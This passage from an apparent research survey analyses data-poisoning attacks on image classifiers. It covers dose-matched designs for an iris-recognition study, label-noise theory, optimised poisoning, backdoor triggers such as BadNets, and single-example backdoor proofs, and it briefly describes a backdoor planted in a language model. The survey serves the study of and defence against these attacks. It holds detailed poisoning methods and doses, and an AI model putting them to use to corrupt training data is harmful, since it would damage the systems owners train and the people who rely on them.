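| Alter them once, after epoch 1 | 0, then 20% | 20% |
| Alter a new 20% after each epoch and restore the old ones | 0, then 20% | 87% |
| Alter 4.5% after each epoch and leave them altered | Rises from 0 to 34% | 34% |
| Use the rising shares in reverse order | Falls from 34% to 0 | 34% |

The iris experiment has roughly 33,100 training images, so each condition would have about 59,600 poisoned presentations out of 331,000. An experimenter can restore images, although a real attacker would have no reason to do so.

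Comparing the rising and falling schedules would isolate the effect of timing, because they use the same shares in opposite order. Comparing poisoning before training with a single round after epoch 1 would show whether that brief access during training helps the attacker. The condition that restores images tests whether it matters that the network trains on the same altered images repeatedly. The network would train on a fixed altered image nine times and might memorise it. If the attacker moved on to new images each time, the network would train on each altered image only about twice on average.

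Al-qudah and colleagues could have run most of this with small changes to their injection code. Every condition would have to use the same alteration, preferably whole-image replacement, since patches can accumulate on one image. Each condition would also need several runs from different random initial weights.

Souly and colleagues used parts of this design when they resumed training a language model from a halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples in a poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). A 50% poisoned batch every fifth step supplies the same average dose as a 10% poisoned batch every step. They compared the runs after equal numbers of poisoned samples. Success depended mainly on that number, but runs with denser batches needed more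 poisoned samples. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate update steps on poisoned data, and packing the samples into fewer batches gives it fewer such steps. The method would also work for indiscriminate poisoning of images, but the result may not hold there because the experiment used text and a backdoor.

An earlier design caps the absolute number of poisoned examples. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, let the attacker change at most $K$ examples in a stream of 400 that trains a simple linear classifier. In one of their baselines, the attacker flips the labels of the first $K$ examples, the last $K$ or a random $K$. Comparing these placements would isolate the effect of timing, but the graphs show only the most damaging of the three, so readers can't see how much the placement mattered.

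In their other attacks, when the attacker cared only about the final classifier, the search for the best examples to alter tended to select ones near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the start if it fell quickly. For a given gradient, a presentation at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights ten times as far as one at 0.01, yet both count as one presentation in $e$. The first dose-matched experiments should therefore keep the learning rate constant.

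Matching the dose also isn't enough if the attacker chooses images differently in the two conditions. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, define the per-round dose as

$$\rho = kb$$

where $k$ is the share of the batch that the attacker can reach and $b$ the share of those labels that the attacker may flip. Each round starts from a clean batch, so the flips don't accumulate. A dose of 10% could mean flipping every label in a tenth of the batch, or flipping a tenth of the labels with access to all of them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wider access was often more damaging at the same $\rho$. Their attacker can see the gradients and picks the labels whose flips do the most harm, and a larger pool contains more of them. Their chosen flips also generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones.

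For an attacker who picks at random, as in the iris experiment, the split between $k$ and $b$ should make no difference on average.

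## Why confidence falls before accuracy does

An attack can lower confidence a lot before any answer changes if it takes probability from the right class and spreads it thinly over all the others, as whole-image replacement does. A short calculation predicts the pattern in the iris experiment, where the top probability fell by up to a quarter but the F-score fell by only one or two points on average.

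### Image replacement as label noise

Suppose an attacker replaces a stored picture with a random training picture but keeps the old label. The old label carries no information about the new picture, so this is the same as labelling the new picture at random. Researchers call this uniform or symmetric label noise because every wrong label is equally likely.

Take $K$ classes with equal numbers of images, and let the attacker replace a share $q$ of the store. Now consider only the stored pictures that show one particular person. A share $1-q$ of them are originals with the right label. The rest are copies, and $1/K$ of those have the right label by luck. The labels on this person's pictures therefore occur in the proportions

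$$\pi_{\text{true}} = 1 - q + \frac{q}{K}, \qquad \pi_{\text{other}} = \frac{q}{K} \text{ for each other class}$$

A network that can't distinguish copies from originals minimizes its cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labels, by predicting exactly these proportions. The derivative of this average loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $P_k - \pi_k$, which is zero only when the predicted probability matches the proportion. The right class's probability is then $1-q$ higher than that of any other class, whatever the number of classes, so it remains the top prediction until the attacker has replaced everything.

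Al-qudah and colleagues never state how many output classes their networks had. They describe 48 people and set aside 100 test images for each, so $K = 48$ is the natural reading. With that value, the best predictions for the last epoch are:

| Setting | Share replaced | Probability of the right person | Probability of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, once | 20% | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 5%, every epoch | 37% | 0.64 | 0.008 |
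| 10%, every epoch | 61% | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| 15%, every epoch | 77% | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 20%, every epoch | 87% | 0.15 | 0.018 |

Even in the last row, the right person is about eight times as likely as any other person. Some iris systems treat a person's two eyes as separate classes, but the last row would hardly change with $K = 96$, at 0.14 against 0.009.

The store holds about 690 pictures of each person. In the last epoch of the harshest run, about 105 of them have the right name and about 12 have each of the 47 wrong names, a gap too large for random variation of a few pictures to close. After twenty rounds at 20%, only about 8 originals per person would remain. The right name would then appear on about 22 pictures and each wrong name on about 14, so random variation would often give one of the wrong names as many pictures as the right one.

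All of this assumes that the attack makes a separate random draw for each image it replaces. If it copied one picture over every image it selected in a round, only a few pictures would have random labels, and the best prediction for any other picture would stay fully confident.

### Training under heavy label noise

Real networks come close to this ideal. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to a clean training set. With 100 noisy images for every clean one, a small network still classified about 91% of MNIST's test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten noisy images per clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, an 18-layer network with five noisy images per clean one put the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of test images. The harshest iris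 run ended with about 6.5 copies per original, within the range Rolnick and colleagues tested.

Their label probabilities are the same as those above, with $q$ written as a ratio of noisy to clean images. They explain the result by cancellation. Wrong labels push the scores in many different directions and largely cancel out within a batch, while the right labels all push the same way. The averaged derivative splits into two parts:

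$$P_k - \pi_k = (1-q)(P_k - y_k) + q\left(P_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The first part is the ordinary clean derivative, weakened by a factor of $1-q$. The second pulls all the probabilities towards equality, and it is zero for an untrained network that already rates every class equally. At $q = 0.87$ such a network starts learning in the right direction with 13% of the normal force. As it grows more confident, the second part pushes back harder, and the two balance at the probabilities in the table.

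Cancellation works better in a large batch. Rolnick and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 32 to 256 made a network more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, more noise didn't lower accuracy.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible classifier as long as the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$. For 48 classes that threshold is about 98%, and wrong labels in the harshest iris run reach about 85%. But the proof describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so it can't guarantee much about training on 33,000 pictures for ten epochs.

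Two differences make the iris attack more harmful to a network than the 2017 experiments. Rolnick and colleagues tried several learning rates at each noise level and kept the best one. An owner who doesn't know about the poison would have no reason to do this. They also never removed a clean image, whereas each replacement in the iris attack may destroy one. They found that losing clean images does more harm than gaining noisy ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 clean images when there were ten noisy images for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The iris store falls to about 4,400 originals by the last epoch, or 93 per person, and this loss could explain some of the drop in F-score.

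The protection depends on the wrong labels being spread out. Rolnick and colleagues also made particular wrong classes more common in the noise, using 20 noisy images per clean one on MNIST. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. An attacker who can read the labels could exploit this by always pasting pictures of one person over pictures of one particular other person. The right label would then no longer outnumber the wrong one once the attacker had replaced half of the store, which takes four rounds at 20%. The iris attack lacks this advantage because it chooses pictures at random.

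A concentrated attack can succeed with few changed labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies sound rather than images, reports that changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made a classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attacker changed only roughly one truck label in six. The clean classifier may already have recognised few trucks, which would explain why so few changes were enough. It would also explain the unchanged accuracy, since losing a class that had been fully correct should have lowered accuracy by almost 3 points.

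### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

A network can also fit wrong labels by memorising individual pictures, which can reduce accuracy much more. A nearest-neighbour classifier is an extreme case, because it copies the label of the most similar stored picture. In the last epoch of the harshest iris run, only about 15% of the stored pictures have the right label. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore be right about 15% of the time, even if the most similar picture always showed the right person. A classifier that pools all 690 pictures of a person would almost always be right.

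In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on clean validation images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then declined as it fitted the wrong ones. The network first learned the patterns that many images share, and later memorised the exceptions.

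They also measured how complicated the network became. For each image, they searched for a nearly identical one that the network would classify differently. The share of images with such a neighbour rose sharply as the network went from learning real patterns to memorising noise, because it had to make small exceptions around mislabelled images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation with little effect on the learning of real patterns.

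Gradients can explain this order. Thousands of pictures of the same person push the weights in similar directions from the first batch onwards. Few other pictures reinforce the push from a single wrong label, so it starts to matter only after the network fits most of the other pictures and their gradients have shrunk.

Later work has kept this account but has not settled the mechanism. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks learned and concluded that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reviews evidence that networks learn general concepts early, but finds no agreement on which parts of a network memorise. It also cites evidence that high test accuracy requires some memorisation, so a model's owner can't simply suppress memorisation.

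The iris runs lasted ten epochs, and the first was clean. Arpit and colleagues trained some of their networks for up to 1,000 epochs, with the noise in place from the start. The iris networks had probably learned the shared patterns and had little time to memorise anything else. Repeated poisoning also keeps changing the data they could memorise. At 20% per round, a copy made after the first epoch has a 17% chance of surviving the next eight rounds. If the owner had trained for longer on the final store, accuracy might have fallen much further.

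### Why the measured fall is smaller

The calculation correctly predicts that confidence falls, but it overstates how far. If a clean network gives the right person a probability near 1, replacing 20% of the images once should lower confidence by about 20 points, and replacing 20% after every epoch should lower it by about 85. For Xception, the network that lost the most confidence, the measured falls were 5% and 24.88%, each a little more than a quarter of the predicted fall.

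One possible reason is that the network lags behind changes in its training data. The share of copies rises throughout a repeated attack, so the network spends most of the run training on cleaner data than it sees at the end. If we use the average share over the run, 55%, the best prediction for the right person is 0.46 instead of 0.15. This is still well below the 0.75 or so that the measured fall implies. Lag is also a weak explanation for the single-round attack, where the share stayed at 20% for nine epochs.

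Memorisation fits the single-round case better, because the network trains on the same wrong labels nine times. It could learn them as exceptions and stay confident about everything else. Checking the network's answers on the copies could distinguish memorisation from hedging. A network that has memorised the copies would give their wrong labels a high probability, while one that hedges would still favour the person in the picture. Al-qudah and colleagues don't report these answers.

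How the attack replaced pictures could also matter. If it copied a single picture in each round, the calculation predicts no fall for ordinary test images, and the measured fall would have to come from the loss of clean pictures and from random labels on a few pictures affecting similar ones. A figure between the two predictions doesn't show which method the attack used.

### A patch in a random place

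The patch version of the attack resembles data augmentation that owners apply on purpose. Cutout, a common form, blanks out a random square in each training image so that the network learns not to rely on one small detail. CutMix pastes in a piece of another training image. If the piece covers 30% of the picture, CutMix also moves 30% of the label to the other image's class.

A small random patch should therefore do little harm, and might even help. It leaves most of the eye visible and the label correct.

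The patch no longer resembles augmentation when it hides what identifies the person. The iris can occupy a small part of an eye photograph, so even a moderate patch might cover it. The label then doesn't match anything visible, and the picture acts as label noise. CutMix adjusts the label to account for this, but the attacker leaves it unchanged. Al-qudah and colleagues also compare whole-image replacement to augmentation, but that comparison is weak because CutMix would give a fully replaced picture the new picture's label.

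The attack also differs from augmentation in how long the changes last. Augmentation normally hides a new random region each time and leaves the stored image intact, so a part hidden in one epoch is usually visible in the next. The attacker's patches stay in the stored image, and later patches can cover what is left. The same patches would do less damage if the attacker restored the images between rounds.

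Many patches may have left the eye recognisable, which could explain why replacing pictures did more damage than patching them when the poisoning was repeated. After a single round, the two had similar effects, perhaps because replacing 20% of the pictures once did so little that there was little difference to measure.

### Poison chosen by optimisation

Random corruption loses most of its effect because the individual errors cancel out. An attacker who knows the network can instead design poisoned images that all shift it in the same direction.

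Lu and colleagues tried this in 2022 with an attack called Total Gradient Descent Ascent. A second neural network slightly alters ordinary training images without changing their labels. At each step, the attack estimates how the victim model's weights would respond to a change in the poison, then adjusts the second network to raise the victim model's loss on validation images. The attacker needs the clean training data and the victim model's design and training procedure.

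Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean training set lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. The same number of flipped labels lowered it by 0.16 points. Designing the poison took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. On MNIST, the attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network, the usual type for images, by at most 1.11 points.

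The attacker's knowledge of the network matters a great deal. On MNIST, a simple linear classifier lost 2.79 points to poison designed against it, but the convolutional network lost only 0.27 points to the same poison. Poison designed against the convolutional network transferred well, and the linear classifier lost 3.22 points to it.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, reversed the procedure. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, starts with the result it wants. The attacker takes a trained network and alters its weights directly until it performs badly, then looks for poison that would make training stay at those bad weights $w$. Training stays put when the average gradient is zero, so the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

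$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. The two attacks lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by the following number of points:

| Poison relative to the clean data | Total Gradient Descent Ascent | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| 10% | 6.28 | 16.40 |
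| 100% | 17.21 | 18.33 |

In the last row, the attacker has added as many images as the owner had, so half of the final training set is poison. Adding more poison helps the attacker, but each further addition helps much less.

These numbers make the newer attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because the poisoned pixels could take values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues forced the values into that range, the loss for the MNIST convolutional network at 3% poison fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points. They don't report this figure for CIFAR-10, where the loss would probably shrink too.

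### Why a small share rarely wrecks a network

The equation for Gradient Canceling partly explains why confidence falls before accuracy. Weights that classify clean images badly produce a large clean gradient, which pushes the weights back toward classifying those images correctly. A small amount of poison can cancel this gradient only if each poisoned image produces a very large gradient in the opposite direction.

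For a two-class linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, there is a hard limit. Measured along the direction of $w$, an image can push against the repair with a force of at most about 0.28, however extreme its pixels. The attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.28}$$

If the clean data exert an opposing force of 0.1, the amount of poison must be at least 36% of the amount of clean data, however the poison is designed. Lu and colleagues derive a similar minimum for deep networks, but there, reaching it doesn't guarantee success.

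The minimum is the amount of poison needed to reach one particular set of bad weights. For the ResNet-18 target it was 129% of the clean data, yet the network still lost almost 14 points with only 3%. The poison evidently led training to other weights that also performed badly. The minimum explains why an attacker can't produce any classifier they like with a little poison, but it doesn't show that a little poison is harmless.

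A large network may also be able to fit the poison without changing much else. Arpit and colleagues found that larger networks did better on noisy MNIST data, and suggested that the spare capacity lets them fit the noise without disturbing what they learn from real images. The attacker has to design poison that the network can't fit separately in this way, before seeing how training turns out.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker that sees the network's current weights during training and designs new poison for every batch. The attacker can't see the owner's batch, so it uses a separate sample of similar images to work out a gradient that would harm the network. It then searches for images that produce roughly this gradient and adds them to the batch.

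With plain gradient descent and poison making up only 1% of each batch, three of four runs on CIFAR-10 diverged, and the attack could push a small convolutional network down to chance accuracy. The poisoned images all had valid pixel values but didn't have to resemble real photographs. When Bouaziz and colleagues required them to stay close to real photographs, the attack weakened. It also failed to break networks trained with Adam, which rescales each update. Even with 20% poison, the strongest version only lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 61.2% and delayed that peak from epoch 4 to epoch 34.

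This attacker knows far more than the one in the iris experiment and uses far less poison. The iris attacker also returns repeatedly during training, but makes the same kind of random change each time, regardless of the network's state. Comparing the two suggests that access during training is most valuable to an attacker who can read the weights and respond to them. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) applies Gradient Canceling to systems that build a classifier on top of an already trained network.

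### When the attacker alters every image

Some attacks ruin a network's accuracy with changes too small to notice, but they usually alter the whole training set. The best-known use "unlearnable examples", pictures that people alter before release to protect them. One method, error-minimising noise, adds a faint pattern to each picture that makes its label easy to predict. The network learns the pattern instead of the object, and then fails on ordinary pictures, which lack the pattern.

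Lu and colleagues tested this method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in their 2022 paper, varying the share of altered images:

| Share altered | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

Altering the first 80% of the images lowers accuracy by about 8 points, and altering the last 20% lowers it by another 67. The network can't use the added pattern to fit clean images, so as long as some remain, it has to learn what the objects look like. Once the attacker has altered every image, nothing in training rewards the network for learning this.

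Accuracy also drops sharply when random label replacement reaches 100%, but for a different reason. Unlearnable examples still show the right object under the right label, but the network has an easier way to fit them than learning to recognize the object. After complete random replacement, the labels contain no information about the pictures, so no training method could recover the classes from them.

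## How much poison a backdoor needs

A backdoor needs far less poisoned data than an attack meant to lower accuracy on ordinary images. When ordinary images are mislabeled, they push the network's weights in a different direction from the correctly labeled images, which usually have the larger effect. A backdoor teaches the network an additional association, between a trigger and a label, that few clean images contradict.

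### How a patch becomes a trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated a backdoor on MNIST's handwritten digits. They first checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image. Then they copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel in that corner of each copy, gave the copies a label of their choice and added them to the training set. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on the mixture.

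A linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of pixel values, shows why this works. Suppose the attacker relabels a copied 7 as a 0. The classifier still gives 0 a low probability, so the push towards 0 is close to its maximum. The update raises class 0's weight on every lit pixel, including the strokes of the 7 and the corner. Training on clean 7s lowers the stroke weights again but leaves the corner weight unchanged, because the gradient for a weight is the push multiplied by the pixel's value, and the corner pixel is zero in a clean image. Over many copies of different digits, the changes to the stroke weights largely cancel, while the changes to the corner weight add up.

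Let $T$ be the set of trigger pixels, each with the value 1 when lit, and let $w_{k,j}$ be the weight of pixel $j$ for class $k$. The trigger then adds $\Delta_k = \sum_{j \in T} w_{k,j}$ to the score of class $k$. An image $x$ with the trigger lands in the target class $t$ when

$$\Delta_t - \Delta_k > z_k(x) - z_t(x) \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the score without the trigger. The left side is a bonus that training has attached to the trigger, and the right side is the gap it has to close. In a clean image the trigger pixels are zero, so these weights contribute nothing and the classifier answers much as it did before.

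A deep network uses the same weights for many patterns, so the separation is less exact. The backdoor still worked very well on MNIST, where Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false label. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's 0.5%, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Some filters in the network's first layer had become detectors for the trigger.

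The results were less clear-cut on photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and it made the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images went from 90.0% to 89.3% with the square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower. Gu and colleagues call these figures comparable, but the bomb trigger lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner might have noticed by checking each class separately.

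The sign network had three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. To make the backdoor stronger, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20, then retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs. Multiplying the weights lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1% and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. The neurons evidently produce much of the backdoor's effect, though the drop on clean signs suggests they are not completely separate from the rest of the network.

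### A few dozen images among 600,000

Gu and colleagues reported that the MNIST attack still worked when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. But their attacker ran the whole training job and sometimes had to change the learning rate or batch size to make training converge.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker without these advantages, who knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a few images. The target is a face-recognition network trained on video frames of 1,283 people, from a collection of about 600,000 frames. The attacker wants the network to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one chosen person.

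Chen and colleagues pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled them all as one target person. The trained network then classified about 90% of faces with the same sunglasses as the target. They counted a success only if the network gave the target a probability above 0.85, a stricter test than most later work applies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

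Five poisoned images were also enough to plant a backdoor when all five were noisy copies of a single photograph. This worked in all ten trials, but only near-copies of that photograph trigger the backdoor. The network has to memorise one picture, which is easier than learning to respond to sunglasses on any face.

Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the collection, but that figure understates their effect on the target's class. In every epoch, the training program drew 90 images of each person from an average of at most about 470. If it treated the poisoned images like the others, they supplied about ten of the target's 90, so more than a tenth of the network's training images for that person were poisoned.

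Chen and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images, blending a faint cartoon picture into 115, 230, 577 or 1,154 training faces. With a slightly stronger version of the picture at test time, the attack succeeded on 24%, 59%, 84% and 94% of faces, respectively. Doubling the picture's strength at test time raised the success rates on the same four networks to 75%, 96%, 99.6% and 99.99%. The number of poisoned images a backdoor needs therefore depends on how strong a trigger the attacker can use later.

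### Two dose curves

Additional poison has a different effect when the attacker only wants to lower accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer tested label flips and a backdoor on the same data. They took 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They either flipped the labels of 5, 10 or 20% of the images at random, or stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square on that share and relabelled those images as class 0. Their models were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, none of which is a deep network.

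For logistic regression on MNIST, the results were:

| Share poisoned | Accuracy lost to label flips | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | −0.05 points | 98.6% |
| 10% | 4.15 points | 0.25 points | 98.9% |
| 20% | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.8% |

Label flips did more damage as their share grew, but the backdoor had already reached its ceiling at 5% (400 images), the lowest rate Khan and Abusaqer tested. It succeeded at least 96.67% of the time in every condition, so its success rate must rise most steeply somewhere below 5%.

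Damage from label flips rose less regularly for the other models. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points, and the linear support vector machine lost slightly less on Fashion-MNIST at 20% than at 10%. Each figure comes from a single run with 2,000 test images, so differences of half a point could easily be due to chance.

Deep networks show more of the backdoor's curve. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. The following averages cover several attacks, and come from runs with a defence called BadExpert that did little to stop them:

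| Share poisoned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 82.4% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 81.0% |
| 1% | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| 5% | 87.9% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 98.7% | 80.1% |

The first 250 poisoned images raised attack success by about 66 points. The next 9,750 added only 32 more, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The averages for 5% and 20% poisoning are a little unreliable because they leave out one of the five attacks on CIFAR-100. That attack poisons only images of the target class, which run out at 1%.

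The condition for a linear classifier explains this shape. The gap between the scores of the currently predicted class and the target class varies from image to image. Success rises quickly while the trigger's bonus passes through the range where most gaps lie, and levels off once the bonus exceeds nearly all of them. By then the network assigns the target label to poisoned training images with high confidence, so training on them barely changes its weights. Label flips have no such ceiling, because each additional wrong label also weakens the evidence for the right one.

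*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) derives similar curves from a theoretical model. It treats each of $k$ poisoned images as an independent push on the score gap. Suppose the pushes average $\mu$ in the attacker's favour, none is larger than $c$, and the initial gap is at most $m$. Once $k\mu$ exceeds $m$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random quantities, gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{(k\mu - m)^2}{2kc^2}\right)$$

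For large $k$ this shrinks exponentially, while the model's loss of clean accuracy grows only in proportion to the poisoned share. In real training, the pushes are not independent, and they weaken as the network learns the trigger, so the argument is more useful for explaining the shape of the curve than for predicting any particular dose.

The poisoning rate at which success begins to rise steeply varies a great deal. *IU* (2026) compares two attacks that plant triggers for every class at once. With two poisoned images per class, 0.16% of the data, one attack succeeded 72% of the time and the other 0.4%. At the higher rates, up to eleven images per class, both reached about 93 to 94%, so a comparison at only those rates would have missed the difference.

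Networks already trained on other data can need even less poison. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), an attack on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, succeeded almost every time with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. But pretraining does not always help the attacker. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained face network, a trigger made of random pixels reached 99.86% success with 11 poisoned images, while the cartoon trigger needed 1,154 to reach 92.7%.

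### Fraction or number

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training set is a fair way to compare attacks. They kept the poison at 1% of the data while they enlarged the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. The number of poisoned images therefore rose from 5 to 500. Success rates changed as follows:

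| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (one chosen image) | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex Polytope (one chosen image) | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Success rates vary within rows, so the percentage alone doesn't determine success. Convex Polytope looks like by far the strongest attack when 1% of 500 images are poisoned, but it is the weakest at 1% of 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that matching percentages isn't enough to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

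The table doesn't show that the number of poisoned images is a better measure. Convex Polytope became much less effective as that number rose a hundredfold. Each attack also used its own network and training procedure, and a larger dataset changes how well the network learns as well as the amount of poison. The Clean-Label Backdoor, for example, involved training from scratch, and a network trained that way on 500 photographs may not learn much.

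Two other experiments in the same paper allow a more direct comparison. Both retrained the last layer of a pretrained network and included runs of Feature Collision with 250 poisoned images. The attack succeeded in 93% of trials when the training set had 2,500 images, but in only 14% when it had 25,000. The number of poisoned images stayed the same while their share fell from 10% to 1%, so the additional clean images made this attack less effective.

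That makes sense for an attack on one untriggered photograph. Feature Collision alters its poisoned images so that the network's internal description of them resembles that of a particular image, such as a photograph of a plane. Clean pictures of similar planes have similar descriptions and the right label, so training on them counteracts the attack. By contrast, clean images don't change the weight of a pixel that is dark in all of them. Each presentation of a poisoned image then moves that weight by the same amount however many clean images surround it, so the effect depends on the number of poisoned presentations.

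Most triggers lie between these extremes. A yellow square on a traffic sign resembles things in clean photographs, such as yellow warning signs, so clean data can counteract part of what the network learns about the square. In such a case, the number of poisoned images needed would probably grow with the dataset, though perhaps more slowly than the dataset does. The results from Schwarzschild and colleagues can't settle this, because both backdoors they tested in the pretrained setting succeeded in at most 10% of trials at every dose.

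Poisoning rates are also hard to compare for clean-label backdoors. The attacker can poison only images that already belong to the target class, so some papers give the rate as a percentage of that class instead of the whole dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does this, and finds that two clean-label attacks succeed only 48% and 2% of the time when 10% of the target class is poisoned. That would be 1% of all images in a dataset with ten equally sized classes but, as Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, 0.01% in one with 1,000.

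Whether a backdoor works also depends on the training procedure, even when the number of poisoned images and the dataset size stay the same. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded in 86% of trials under its original training procedure. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added ordinary data augmentation and rescaled the pixel values, it succeeded in 1% of trials.

### One poisoned example

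In principle, one poisoned example can be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who has not seen any of the training data. The attack works by making the single example very large.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. It has one weight vector $f$, and training minimises

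$$\frac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f \cdot x_i)$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every example whose score is on the wrong side of the boundary or less than 1 away from it, and $C$ sets how much these penalties count. The attacker must know $C$, the number $n$ of clean examples, a limit $R$ on the length of each example's vector, and a limit $M$ on the size of the classifier's scores.

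The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, with the label $+1$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost all others, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and any clean example is below some small number $\tau$.

Now suppose that training ended with the poisoned example's score still below 1. At the minimum, $f$ is $C$ times a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a factor between 0 and 1. For an example with a score below its margin, that factor is 1. So the poisoned example's own score would satisfy

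$$f \cdot x_p \;\geq\; C r^2 - C n \tau R r$$

The example's pull on its own score grows with the square of its length, while the combined opposition of the clean examples grows only in proportion to its length. If $r$ is large enough, the right side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. Solving for $r$ gives the condition in the theorem:

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

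The poisoned example must then have a score of at least 1. At test time the attacker adds $M x_p$ to an input, which raises its score by at least $M$. This is enough to bring any clean input's score to zero or above, which the classifier counts as class $+1$.

In the theorem, the attacker uses one long poisoned example instead of many poisoned examples. The required length contains the term $n\tau R$, so doubling the clean data roughly doubles the length for a given $\tau$. The amount of poison therefore still depends on the size of the dataset, even though the attacker adds only one example.

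The guarantee can also require a poisoned example too long to be a valid image. With 1,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, $\tau = 0.15$ holds with a probability of about 97%. The poisoned example would then have to be about 150 times as long as the longest clean image, which would put its pixel values far outside the valid range.

The dependence on $n$ disappears in one case, when the attacker knows a direction that the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always dark. Then $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear classifier then gives exactly the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one. This case idealizes the corner-pixel trigger from *BadNets*. But if the owner averages the training penalties instead of adding them up, $C$ is in effect divided by $n$, and the required length grows with the square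 root of the dataset's size.

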